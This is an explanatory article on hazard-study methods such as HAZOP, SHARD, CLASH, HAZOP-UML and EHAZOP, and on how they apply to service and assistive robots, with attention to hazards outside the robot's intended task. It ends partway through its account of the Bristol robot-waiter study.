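# Hazard identification for robots and autonomous systems, and how well it covers hazards outside the intended task

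## What is a hazard study, and how is one done in a chemical plant?

A hazard study is a structured, recorded search for ways a system could cause harm. A team of engineers and operators usually does this while the system is still only drawings, because changes become expensive later. The best-known form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s and other engineers have since adapted to software, robots and automated vehicles. A robot that works among people encounters things that a fence keeps out of a chemical plant, so anyone adapting the method needs to know what the team examines in a chemical plant and what it assumes.

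### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual definitions come from *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the current standard on the method from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to assets or to the environment. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a cylinder of toxic gas or a robot arm that swings without warning. The official definition of risk is very broad ("effect of uncertainty on objectives"), but engineers mostly express risk as the consequences of an event combined with their likelihood. A gas cylinder is the same hazard in a locked store as in a busy corridor, but the risk differs a good deal.

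Finding hazards comes before estimating risks. The flow chart in *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 6 Hazard Analysis* (2011), guidance for industry from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, begins with hazard identification. The next steps are to estimate likelihood and consequences, calculate the risk, and compare it with criteria. An analyst who misjudges the likelihood of a leak can correct the figure later, but a leak that nobody thought of is left out of the calculation, which amounts to giving it a risk of zero.

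Nobody can prove that a hazard study has found every hazard, because a system's working life and surroundings have no fixed limits (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014, *Environmental Hazard Analysis*). Hazard studies instead give analysts a classification of hazard types, and the analysts use their own knowledge and intuition to identify particular events.

### From a phenol plant to an international standard

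HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was scaling up its plants quickly in the early 1960s, with mixed results. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. In 1964 one of ICI's divisions examined the design of a new phenol plant using method study, a technique for questioning each step of a piece of work. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations in the process and their consequences. The developed method was tried on a boiler plant in 1968, which Crawley counts as the year HAZOP was born.

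Some accounts date HAZOP to the 1970s, which is when people outside ICI learned of it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* credits the first publication to Lawley, in 1974. That year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) traces the disaster to a bypass line that the plant's operators had added without fully assessing the change. SCI reports that the first HAZOP course outside ICI came shortly afterwards and was fully booked. The British chemical industry's association issued a guide to HAZOP in 1977. The first international standard, IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, appeared in 2001, and a new edition replaced it in 2016.

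### The procedure

A HAZOP team has about five to eight members, according to the NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011). For a new chemical plant, these could be an independent chairperson, the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. A recorder takes the minutes. Crawley says the leader should not name a problem, even after seeing the same one elsewhere, because doing so can demotivate the team.

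The team works from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the plant's lines, vessels, valves and sensors. It divides the plant into parts, often a single pipe with the vessels at either end. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004) warns that the team may miss deviations if the parts are too large. If they are too small, the work becomes tedious and the team may separate a cause from its consequences.

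For each part, the process designer explains the design intent, which is how the part should behave. A feed line, for example, might have to carry a certain liquid from a tank to a reactor at a stated rate, pressure and temperature. Each of these quantities is a parameter. The team then combines a guide word with a parameter to form a deviation from the intent. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "temperature" give "high temperature". IEC lists seven basic guide words and four for time and order, and allows a team to add others before the sessions begin.

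| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No, not | Nothing of the intent happens | No flow in a feed line |
| More | Too much of a quantity | High pressure |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | Low flow through a leaking pipe |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something extra | Impurities in the feed |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One component missing from a mixture |
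| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | Flow back towards the tank |
| Other than | Something else happens entirely | Transfer of the wrong material |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | A valve opens ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Cooling starts after the due time |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | Heating precedes mixing |
| After | Too late in a sequence | Mixing follows heating |

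Guide words and parameters form a grid, and the team can go through it one parameter or one guide word at a time. Some combinations make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", so the leader usually picks the useful ones beforehand. Crawley remembers studies in the 1980s that applied every guide word to every parameter, and team members who objected when a leader sensibly left one out.

For each credible deviation, the team looks for causes, then consequences, then safeguards already in the design. If the safeguards seem inadequate, the team records an action and the person responsible. When describing consequences, the team assumes that active protection such as a relief valve has failed, because otherwise it could overlook the accidents that the protection prevents. The NSW Department of Planning advises teams to record safeguards even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes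 one without knowing its purpose. It also advises them to identify problems during the study and solve them later. A study of a large process can still take one to four weeks of meetings and two to six weeks of writing up, according to estimates that the U.S. Department of Energy reproduces.

### No flow and reverse flow in a feed line

The same handbook contains a partial HAZOP of a line that carries hydrogen fluoride (HF) to a vaporiser and on towards a reactor. HF can kill through the lungs or the skin. The rows for "no flow" and "low flow" are roughly as follows.

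| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Valve V-19 closed, or vaporiser inlet plugged or frozen | The process downstream loses its HF; effects unknown | None known | Find out the effects and what protection exists |
| No flow | Line rupture | HF escapes; possible deaths | None | None, since a rupture is unlikely and the pipe has protection against impact |
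| Low flow | V-19 partly closed, or inlet partly plugged | Sudden local boiling opens a relief device, and HF goes up the stack | Stack tall enough to disperse it | None |
| Low flow | As above | HF escapes into the storage area; possible deaths | A closed valve, V-28, forces the release up the stack | Consider ways to make sure V-28 is closed during operation |

The team must list causes separately because a closed valve and a burst pipe both produce "no flow" at the vaporiser, but only the burst pipe poisons people nearby. In the first row, the team did not know the answer, and the action was to find out. In the second, it dismissed a possibly fatal release as unlikely, which is a judgement of risk made during a search for hazards. Judging risk and searching for hazards are separate in principle, but HAZOP meetings constantly mix them.

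The HF table's only entry for "reverse flow" is "None". A line feeding a reactor can need a fuller entry. The guide-word table from Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian power company, lists typical causes of reverse flow, including a rupture upstream, backpressure, and a reaction downstream that creates high pressure. Mocellin and colleagues add emergency venting, incorrect operation, and a defective check valve, which is meant to let fluid pass only one way.

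Suppose the reaction runs too fast and the pressure in the reactor rises above the pressure in the feed line. The reactor's contents flow back into the supply tank and mix with the raw material. The tank was not designed for a reaction, so it may overheat or burst. The existing safeguard is a check valve in the line. The team ignores this valve when writing down the consequence, then asks who inspects it and how often. If the answers are poor, the team might assign the instrument engineer to consider adding a second, automatic shut-off valve.

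The handbook does identify a backflow hazard elsewhere in the HF system, using what-if analysis, a looser method in which the team asks free-form questions. One question was what happens if the nitrogen supply fails. HF can then contaminate the nitrogen line, and check valves protect against this. The handbook's HAZOP table covers only the HF line, so the choice of which part to study determined whether this hazard could come up.

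The NSW Department of Planning describes guide words as a means of exploring "every conceivable way" of departing from the design intention. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure gives practitioners a false sense of completeness. Their caution seems right, and the department's claim in any case covers only departures from a written intention. The IEC acknowledges that most written intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. It asks teams to consider extreme weather and interference by third parties too, but the teams have to raise these themselves.

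### Failures of functions and failures at the boundary

A full HAZOP needs detailed drawings. Earlier in the design, engineers may have only a list of what the system should do, and a study based on that list is called a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA). The abbreviation causes confusion because American chemical regulation also uses it for "process hazard analysis", a general term that includes HAZOP. Once the structure and interfaces of the design are clear, engineers call the study a functional or system hazard analysis.

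The aircraft industry's version, functional hazard assessment, starts from functions. As Dogramadzi and colleagues describe it, analysts take each functional requirement and suppose three failure conditions:

- the function fails to operate when intended;
- it operates when nobody intended it to;
- it operates wrongly or misleadingly.

Wheel brakes, for example, could fail to brake after landing, brake during take-off, or brake on one side only. The analysts discard implausible conditions and work out the consequences of the others for each phase of flight, since a brake failure that matters on the runway may be harmless during cruise. They grade severity by how many people would be hurt and how badly, and the results go into a risk assessment.

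HAZOP examines whatever crosses the boundary of the system, which may be material, energy, force or information. In HAZOP, the brake failures are deviations in a force, which may be absent, present when there should be none, or greater on one side than the other. Later versions changed the guide words or the description of the system. One of them, SHARD, is for computer-based systems. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes another, HAZOP-UML, which is for diagrams of people and robots interacting.

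Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the two starting points are equivalent. A fault inside a system can hurt someone outside only by changing what crosses the system's boundary. Every internal failure that matters is therefore both a failure of some function and an error at the boundary, so a complete list of either kind includes them all.

The argument is sound if the list is complete, but a complete list is hard to produce in practice. The argument also covers only failures that begin inside the system. A robot can knock over a toddler while driving at its specified speed along its specified route. In that case no function has failed, and nothing at the system's boundary departs from what the designer specified.

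### Mission tasks and everything else

The usual terms for hazards of this last kind come from a trial hazard study of a robot waiter by the same Bristol group. A mission task is one the robot must perform to fulfil its intended purpose. A non-mission interaction is a foreseeable encounter, outside any mission task, with something in the environment, and a non-mission hazard is one that arises from such an encounter. For a café robot, carrying a drink to a customer is a mission task, a child running across its path is a non-mission interaction, and the possible collision is a non-mission hazard.

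The word "foreseeable" limits the category to events that designers could reasonably expect to happen occasionally, even if any given journey is unlikely to include one.

Some non-mission hazards arise between missions. Dogramadzi and colleagues count as non-mission tasks whatever a robot must do to "survive" between missions and stay ready for the next. For example, a cleaner can trip over a café robot that is charging after closing time, or splash water into its charging contacts. If a study examined only the steps of serving a drink, none of those steps would prompt the analysts to consider the cleaner.

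## How were the guide words changed for software and robots?

A café robot has no feed lines or vessels, so a team running a HAZOP on one must first decide what takes their place. Engineers faced the same problem with computers in the early 1990s. Software has no flow, pressure or temperature. Its parts exchange information, which can be missing, unwanted, badly timed or wrong. "More" makes sense for a pressure but not for a signal that is either on or off, and it is hard to say what "reverse flow" of a speed reading would be.

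The chemical industry had used its guide words for about thirty years. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Pumfrey (1999) reports that engineers doubted whether the same words could be interpreted for software at all. Function-by-function analysis, as in the aircraft industry, was already widely used for software, but Pumfrey found no good published guidance on what it means for a program to operate "wrongly". Most analysts took it to mean producing a wrong value, so they overlooked programs that produce the right value at the wrong time.

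### Defence Standard 00-58

ICI, where HAZOP began, developed a method for plant computers called CHAZOP (computer HAZOP). Despite the name, it was a checklist drawn from ICI's incident records, with questions on matters such as power supply and control of the code. ICI applied it to every new programmable controller from 1988. Pumfrey considers the questions too general for analysing computer safety elsewhere. In 1992 a paper by Earthy proposed a HAZOP of data flow diagrams, which show the information passing between the parts of a program, but the paper contained no guide words. Burns and Pitblado soon suggested "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" for signals and actions, and a separate study of the human operators.

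The UK Ministry of Defence pushed for a common method. A draft of its safety standard 00-56 named HAZOP as a technique that the ministry could require on defence projects, but contractors had little guidance on how to apply it to computers. The ministry convened a panel from military and related industries, then hired Cambridge Consultants to write the guidance. This became Defence Standard 00-58, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996), which is also meant as a self-contained guide to a HAZOP of any system.

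The second edition, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), has separate chapters on the design representation, its attributes, the guide words, and how to interpret each combination of attribute and guide word. The design representation replaces the piping diagram, and the attributes replace the parameters. For a data flow, the attributes might be its value and its timing. Interpretation needs its own chapter because "late" can mean different things for a sensor reading and an alarm. Another standard superseded the UK Ministry of Defence's in December 2004, and the ministry's safety guidance now describes HAZOP as mainly a technique for continuous processes, procedures and sequences of operations.

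### SHARD and the idea of a service

Pumfrey developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) at York, mostly between 1994 and 1996, and commented on drafts of the defence standard. He took his guide words from research on how computers fail rather than adapting the ones used for chemical plants. SHARD is built around the idea of a service, which is the communication of one piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. The communication may be absent or unwanted, it may come early or late, and its value may be wrong.

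Wrong values were originally classed as coarse or subtle. The recipient can detect a coarse error, such as a temperature outside the possible range, but not a subtle one, because the value is plausible.

Suppose a café robot is moving at 1 metre per second. Its obstacle detector sends the wheel controller a stop command that includes a braking rate, normally 2 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so the robot should stop in 0.25 metres. The SHARD words give the following deviations.

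| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No stop command reaches the controller | The robot drives into the obstacle |
| Commission | A stop command arrives with nothing in the way | Hot drinks spill, or someone behind walks into the robot |
| Early | The stop arrives before a "move" command that it should have followed | The controller obeys "move" last, and the robot sets off |
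| Late | The stop arrives 0.3 seconds after it should | The robot travels another 0.3 metres |
| Wrong value, coarse | The braking rate is negative | The controller can reject it, but needs a safe default |
| Wrong value, subtle | The braking rate is 0.5 instead of 2 | The stopping distance grows from 0.25 metres to 1 metre |

Each guide word can have several meanings. If the detector repeats the stop command ten times a second, losing one message delays the stop by a tenth of a second, while losing all of them prevents it. Pumfrey therefore asks analysts to consider single, repeated and periodic omissions separately. Some guide words may not apply. For example, if the stop command is a bare electrical pulse with no data in it, "wrong value" is meaningless. The analyst writes "not applicable" in that row so that a later reader knows somebody considered it.

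For each deviation the analyst looks for causes under three headings:

- Primary causes are faults in the communication itself, such as a broken wire or a crash in the program that sends the command.
- Secondary causes come from elsewhere, such as bad data from the robot's laser scanner.
- Command causes are wrong instructions to a sender that works properly, for example when the operating system never gives the detector program its turn to run.

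The analyst then records the effects, any existing means of detection and protection, and either a reason for accepting the design or a recommendation to change it. A glass door that the laser scanner cannot detect would belong under the secondary causes of an omitted stop, but the analyst would still have to think of it.

In SHARD, Pumfrey starts with a system's outputs and works back through the design, whereas Defence Standard 00-58 recommends starting at the inputs. A computer can hurt people only through its outputs, so if no deviation in an output is dangerous, the parts that feed only that output need little study.

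The analyst must also check that the intended behaviour is safe, because the specification may be wrong. This check could in principle catch the robot that knocks over a toddler while doing what its designers specified. But SHARD has no prompts for it, and the analyst uses the guide words only after accepting the intended behaviour or recommending a change to it.

### What the SHARD trials changed

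Pumfrey's first version had a table of specialised guide words for each combination of data type and communication method. He tried it with a team of five on an avionics subsystem. In two days they analysed only seven data flows, but they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had left out. They kept having to revise the table, and they could not agree whether "detectable" errors were those that could be detected in principle or only those that the proposed design would detect. The team preferred to use the six basic words as prompts for discussion.

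A longer trial, on a computer-assisted braking system, took two researchers about 300 hours and covered 73 deviations in nine main data flows. The trial showed that detectability matters for every kind of deviation, since a missing or late message can also go unnoticed. Pumfrey moved detectability to a separate column, which left the five guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. Descriptions of SHARD that include coarse and subtle values therefore refer to its earlier form.

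In one trial, an engineer at British Aerospace Airbus applied SHARD to a partly completed design and found a fault that the project team had discovered only during rig testing. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one fault distorts the figure, and concludes that SHARD costs about as much as other methods.

He also draws two overlapping sets, one of the deviations a system can really have and one of those the guide words suggest. Some suggested deviations are impossible, and considering them wastes time but does no other harm. He acknowledges that the guide words almost certainly miss some possible deviations, and that only a perfect observer would know which ones.

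### Construction robots and CLASH

SHARD follows information, such as a stop command, but a robot also has a heavy, moving body. Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, considered this problem for LUCIE, a robot excavator at Lancaster University that could swing its arm and cab through a full circle. A fence kept the public off the site, but nothing separated the machine from the workers.

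They reviewed three established methods and found shortcomings in each. HAZOP, in its basic form, suited existing technology and continuous chemical processes. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) lists the ways each component can fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for probability, seriousness and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to give a criticality rating. It identifies only accidents that begin with a failure, so it misses those that begin with a wrong requirement. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, so somebody must think of the accident first. All three methods also depend on what the team already knows, which is a serious weakness with a new kind of machine.

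They proposed CLASH (Consequence Led Analysis of Safety and Hazards), which uses kinds of harm as guide words. They took a starting list from a draft British standard for earth-moving machinery, including crushing, shearing, trapping, electrocution and hearing loss. The team would apply these words in a HAZOP, use fault trees to find the causes, and redesign the machine. After several rounds, they would use FMECA to rank the remaining risks.

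Starting from harm lets the team identify a hazard without first finding a deviation, an advantage that Seward and colleagues do not spell out. For example, applying the word "crushing" to LUCIE's swinging arm can lead the team to consider a worker standing behind the cab, even when the arm is moving at its specified speed through its specified arc. However, a list of harms gives little help with the circumstances, such as why the worker was there. Seward and colleagues offered CLASH as a basis for future work and reported no trial results, so how well it finds hazards remains open to argument.

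### Guide words for diagrams of people and robots

HAZOP-UML, from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, France, keeps most of the chemical guide words but applies them to UML diagrams. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to design systems. Guiochet uses three of them. Use cases describe what a person wants to do with the robot, sequence diagrams show the exchanges between person and robot in order, and state machines show the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

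The running example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame for elderly people who have trouble with walking and orientation. It has a motorised base and a moving handlebar, and it helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. It also monitors their heartbeat and fatigue.

#### Use cases

In a use case, the guide words apply to conditions. Preconditions must hold before the task starts, postconditions must hold when it ends, and invariants must hold throughout. "Standing up" has nine:

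- Four preconditions: the patient is sitting, the robot is waiting to begin the operation, the robot is in front of the patient, and the battery has enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again.
- Two postconditions: the patient is standing, and the robot is in the mode for walking, in which it yields to the patient's push.
- Three invariants: the patient holds both handles, the robot stays in standing-up mode, and the patient's physiological readings are acceptable.

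Six guide words apply to each condition, which gives 9 × 6 = 54 possible deviations for this one use case. The table shows the guide words applied to the precondition that the robot is in front of the patient. The example for "no" is Guiochet's, and the others are illustrations.

| Guide word | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No, none | Nothing checks the condition, so it may be true or false | The patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position |
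| Other than | The check gives the wrong answer | The robot registers that it is in front when it is to one side |
| As well as | The check is right, but other unexpected conditions hold too | The robot is in front, and a bag lies between it and the patient |
| Part of | The check covers only some of the condition | The robot is at the right distance but at the wrong angle |
| Early | The check happens too soon | The robot passes the check, and the patient then shifts along the bed |
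| Late | The check happens too late | The handlebar is already rising when the robot checks its position |

For each deviation, the analyst records the effect on the use case, the real-world effect, the severity, possible causes and any recommendation. Applied to the battery condition, the guide word "no" describes a robot that starts the operation with too little charge. The robot stops partway and the patient may lose balance or fall, although Guiochet thinks the patient would most likely drop back onto the seat. The analyst recommends calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. "Other than" includes the opposite mistake, in which the robot refuses to start even though the battery has enough charge. The analyst lists the patient's confusion as the effect and makes no recommendation.

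Of the six guide words, "as well as" is the most relevant to hazards outside the task. It prompts the analyst to imagine anything else that might be true at the same time, such as a visitor or pet being present or the floor being wet, but it doesn't specify which possibilities to consider.

#### Sequence diagrams

In a sequence diagram, the guide words apply to messages. Guiochet uses "message" broadly to include button presses, spoken commands and physical contact. When a patient pulls on the handles to begin standing up, the pull is a message and its force is one of the message's arguments. Each message has five attributes, and there are 29 pairings of attribute and guide word. The examples here are again illustrations.

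| Attribute | Guide words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No, other than, as well as, more than, less than, before, after, part of, reverse | The patient pulls on the handles before the robot is ready |
| Timing | As well as, early, later | An alarm sounds a minute after a fall |
| Sender and receiver | No, other than, as well as, reverse, more, less | The alarm goes to the wrong member of staff |
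| Condition on the message | No, other than, as well as, part of, late | The robot wrongly registers that the handlebar has reached the end of its travel |
| Arguments | No, more, less, as well as, part of, other than | The patient pulls much harder than the designers assumed |

SHARD also examines communication, but here a person can be the sender, so the study examines human mistakes in the same way as software faults. This is probably the largest change from SHARD. Guiochet notes that earlier combinations of HAZOP and UML had neglected human error.

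#### State machines

In a state machine, the guide words apply to the changes between operating modes. Each change has a destination, an event that triggers it, sometimes a condition, and an action that follows. "Other than", applied to the destination, means the robot enters the wrong mode. "No", applied to the event, means the robot changes mode without a trigger. "More", applied to the action, means the action's result is too large, as when the handlebar rises too far.

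### Results from three robot projects

Guiochet reports on three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI concerned mobile factory robots with arms that worked among people, and MIRAS concerned the walking frame. In each project, one trained analyst drew the diagrams, and robotics and domain experts, including hospital doctors for MIRAS, checked them. The analyst then examined the deviations alone, a colleague reviewed the work, and the experts discussed the resulting hazards. The table gives the results for use cases and sequence diagrams. "Interpreted" deviations are those for which the analyst found a meaning worth recording.

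| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Condition deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Condition deviations interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Message deviations interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, which is modest for more than a thousand deviations and supports Guiochet's claim that the number of combinations stays manageable. Many combinations need little thought, and many others lead to the same hazard. In MIRAS, for instance, the analysis of the use cases identified a fall caused by the robot 51 times.

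The proportions are harder to interpret. For conditions and messages combined, the PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations, the MIRAS analyst 30 per cent and the SAPHARI analyst 6 per cent, yet SAPHARI produced the most hazards. The projects differed, but so did the analysts (an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student), and Guiochet acknowledges that interpretations vary from one analyst to another. The counts show how much material the analysts covered but give little indication of how much each analyst noticed.

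The guide words also differed in usefulness. In PHRIENDS, "other than" produced 95 deviations of conditions, and the analyst interpreted all of them. "Late" produced 39, of which the analyst interpreted three. For "as well as", the analyst interpreted 23 of 41 deviations of conditions, but only 13 of 91 for the order of messages.

MIRAS provides the best evidence that the method finds hazards other studies miss. A safety analyst and robotics experts had also carried out a preliminary hazard analysis in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found every hazard on the workshop's list and added others, and Guiochet's table of results attributes six of the sixteen hazards to the workshop. Two of the additions concern people who are not using the robot: a collision with somebody other than the patient, and a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an intervention. The second came up only once, during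 the use-case analysis. A method built around tasks can therefore identify some hazards involving bystanders. The comparison does not show what both studies missed, because neither list was checked against what happened when people used the robot.

Only the MIRAS analyst examined the state machine, which had 9 states and 19 transitions. The analyst considered 215 deviations and made recommendations for 161, but found no hazards beyond those already identified from the other diagrams. Guiochet still sees some value in this step because it identifies other causes and leads to different recommendations.

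#### Working alone

Guiochet presents the single analyst as an advantage because the experts' knowledge is already in the diagrams. Pumfrey's experience with SHARD suggests that working alone is a disadvantage. When one of his two researchers worked alone on the braking system, progress per hour was significantly slower. The researcher ran out of ideas or got stuck in detail, and doubted whether the work was complete. Pumfrey also concluded that large teams were wasteful for detailed designs, and that two people with different strengths seemed to work best. HAZOP-UML gives a lone analyst more structure than SHARD did, which may explain some of the difference, but that structure doesn't help the analyst find an encounter that the experts left out of the diagrams.

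#### Limits of the method

Guiochet states that HAZOP-UML "does not identify all hazards". The method has the limits of any hazard study, and it concentrates on operational hazards, which are those linked to the robot's tasks and its interactions with people. It leaves out hazards such as electrocution and explosion, which machine standards already cover. The diagrams and tables also do not explicitly represent the surroundings. The same scenario might have different deviations and consequences in poor light, and Guiochet calls this an open issue.

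He still concludes that the guide words are sufficient to find all the major hazards. Three projects by one laboratory are weak evidence for that, particularly as he accepts that a formal demonstration is impossible. It seems right to rely on the more cautious statement.

The method has been used in practice. *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* (2013), by Guiochet and three colleagues, describes how they used the MIRAS results in a structured argument for the robot's safety while it was in clinical validation. LAAS-CNRS no longer supports the method's software tool, but lists the French company STERELA among its industrial users.

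### Ethical hazards of assistive robots

All of these methods mainly cover physical injury. A robot that reminds an older person to take medicine can do other kinds of harm, for example by watching the person without proper consent. The British standard BS 8611 lists such ethical hazards but has no procedure for finding them in a particular robot. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Holthaus and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure that uses seven guide words to generate "what if" questions about what the robot does.

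They tried it on ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire. ARI had three functions to examine:

- it reminds the user to take medication at a set time;
- it detects from activity and expression that the user is lonely, and offers a video call with a relative;
- it suggests stretching exercises after a period without movement, then monitors them and gives feedback.

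The five participants were the paper's own authors. They recorded 21 cases where an ethical hazard applied to these functions, and two of the hazards were not in BS 8611. This is reasonable for a proof of concept, but people who design a method are likely to be unusually good at using it.

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) extended the work into a family of methods. EHAZOP now has eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy. A deviation now means a departure from what the user expects, instead of from what the designer intended. For example, participants might ask what happens if the robot acts with more autonomy than the user expects. A robot can deviate in this way while behaving exactly as designed, and the older methods' definition of a deviation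 excludes such cases.

#### Writing the description first

People without technical training cannot easily question a robot they do not understand, so X-HAZOP begins by improving written descriptions of the robot, such as user stories. The method for doing this is called CHAZOP, for creative HAZOP, and is unrelated to ICI's computer checklist. Participants apply words such as "too much", "late" and "never" to the plot, setting, characters and other elements of a text. For example, they might ask what would change if the reader met a character earlier. The revised text becomes the starting material for EHAZOP.

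Menon and colleagues tested the two halves separately. Writers tried CHAZOP in two workshops at a Belfast arts centre. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) reports 11 participants in total, and between 82 and 90 per cent agreed that CHAZOP helped them creatively. However, the texts were the writers' own fiction, not descriptions of robots.

EHAZOP also had two workshops. One was the session with ARI. In the other, 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield examined the same three functions with Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot.

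#### What the participants found

The combined list from the two EHAZOP workshops has 16 entries. Many are familiar from BS 8611, including loss of privacy, deception and a user who comes to prefer the robot to other people. Three are absent from the standard:

- Erosion of confidence: the robot keeps suggesting that the user is lonely, and the user begins to doubt their own feelings.
- Lack of associative control: the robot offers company as a remedy for something bad, and the user begins to associate socialising with that.
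- Cultural flattening: the user takes the robot's prompts as the norm and loses touch with their own culture, which may value stillness or silence.

The pupils noticed the robot's disregard for cultural differences more quickly than the researchers had. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants' different backgrounds, which fits their argument for involving more kinds of people.

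Of the pupils who answered the question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. No comparison group discussed the robot without guide words, so the study could not test this opinion. Neither group had time to apply every guide word to every function. Menon and colleagues do not claim that their results are statistically significant. Their participants were university researchers and schoolchildren, while the robots are meant largely for people who are old, frail or disabled.

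Workshop participants found the open discussion after the guide words the most useful part. Pumfrey's avionics team had similarly decided that the words work best as discussion starters. Menon and colleagues suggest that the facilitator should stop leading during the open discussion and only take notes. They plan a combined workshop that would run from the first written description of a robot to a finished list of hazards.

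## Why can such a study miss hazards outside the robot's task?

The distinction between mission tasks and non-mission interactions came out of a hazard study that did not go as planned. In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory were contributing to ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots such as domestic helpers and powered exoskeletons. They wanted to find more hazards for the standard's list of those that many robots share, and to see how well existing hazard analysis methods suit autonomous machines. They used one of these methods to analyse a robot waiter that they had designed on paper and did not intend to build in full.

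### The waiter's task model

To describe the robot, the team used hierarchical task analysis, which splits a goal into tasks and subtasks and states the order in which they happen. The waiter's goal was to deliver an ordered drink to a customer, and it had seven main tasks:

1. wait for a new customer;
2. get the order;
3. get the drink from the bar;
4. deliver it;
5. ask whether the customer is satisfied, and deal with any complaint;
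6. deal with a drink that is unavailable;
7. deal with a customer who has gone missing.

The first five are the normal sequence, and the last two cover foreseeable problems with the service. For example, if the customer has left by the time the drink arrives, the robot searches around the table for a fixed time and then takes the drink back to the bar.

The team then matched each task to a general model of an autonomous agent from NASA's Goddard centre. The model separates processes such as perceiving the surroundings, storing a map of them, choosing the next action and driving the motors. With it, the team could name possible causes of failure before anyone had chosen a sensor or written any software.

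The study also lists its assumptions. The robot has one arm, carries drinks in an internal compartment, serves one drink at a time and comes only when called. A bartender, human or artificial, puts the drinks in known places on the bar. The drinks come in lidded polystyrene cups or plastic bottles, and hot ones need no special handling. The floor is flat, on a single storey, with no stairs. Spills at the bar drain away or staff clean them up promptly. The robot might work in a laboratory lounge, a restaurant, a bar, a robotics conference or a home.

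Some of these assumptions excluded hazards from consideration before the first session. A team that has assumed a flat floor has little reason to discuss a hole in it. But the list of venues gives a team reason to consider more hazards, since homes often contain stairs, small children and pets.

### Six sessions on serving a drink

The team held six sessions between April and June 2011, with the paper's authors as the only participants. They chose SHARD because its guide words describe both the service a function provides and the information that crosses a boundary, and their model of the waiter contained both. They used SHARD's earlier set of six guide words. The work was slow, so they analysed only enough of the model to demonstrate the method.

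The published sample covers one guide word, "omission", applied to the task of picking up a drink. These are some of its entries.

| Failure | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The arm does not move | The customer gets no drink; no effect on safety | None |
| The wrist does not reach the right place | The arm knocks over other drinks on the bar | None, given the assumption about drainage |
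| The arm drives into the table | Damage to the arm or table, and possible later hazards from a damaged arm | Proximity sensors on the arm |
| The gripper holds the cup too weakly | The cup slips, either at the bar or later over the floor | Separate pressure sensing, or conical cups |
| The gripper holds the cup in the wrong place | The cup spins and spills | A different gripper, for example with four fingers |
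| The compartment door stays shut | The arm smashes into it, leaving liquid and sharp pieces on the floor | Away from the bar, the robot stops and signals the spill |

For the collision with the table, the team listed causes in every relevant part of the agent model: a controller fault, a sensor fault, an error in the robot's map of the room or of the cup, and a motor fault. Dogramadzi and colleagues consider these results typical of such studies of ordinary machines, and useful as a source of safety requirements.

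In this sample, the arm hits only the table, the drinks and the compartment door, all of which are part of the robot or its task. The sample includes no collision with a person, although a human bartender could easily be reaching for the same cup.

### What the guide words left out

As the sessions went on, the team found that the discussion was not following the guide words as intended. People talked less about how each element might fail and more about where the robot was and what was around it.

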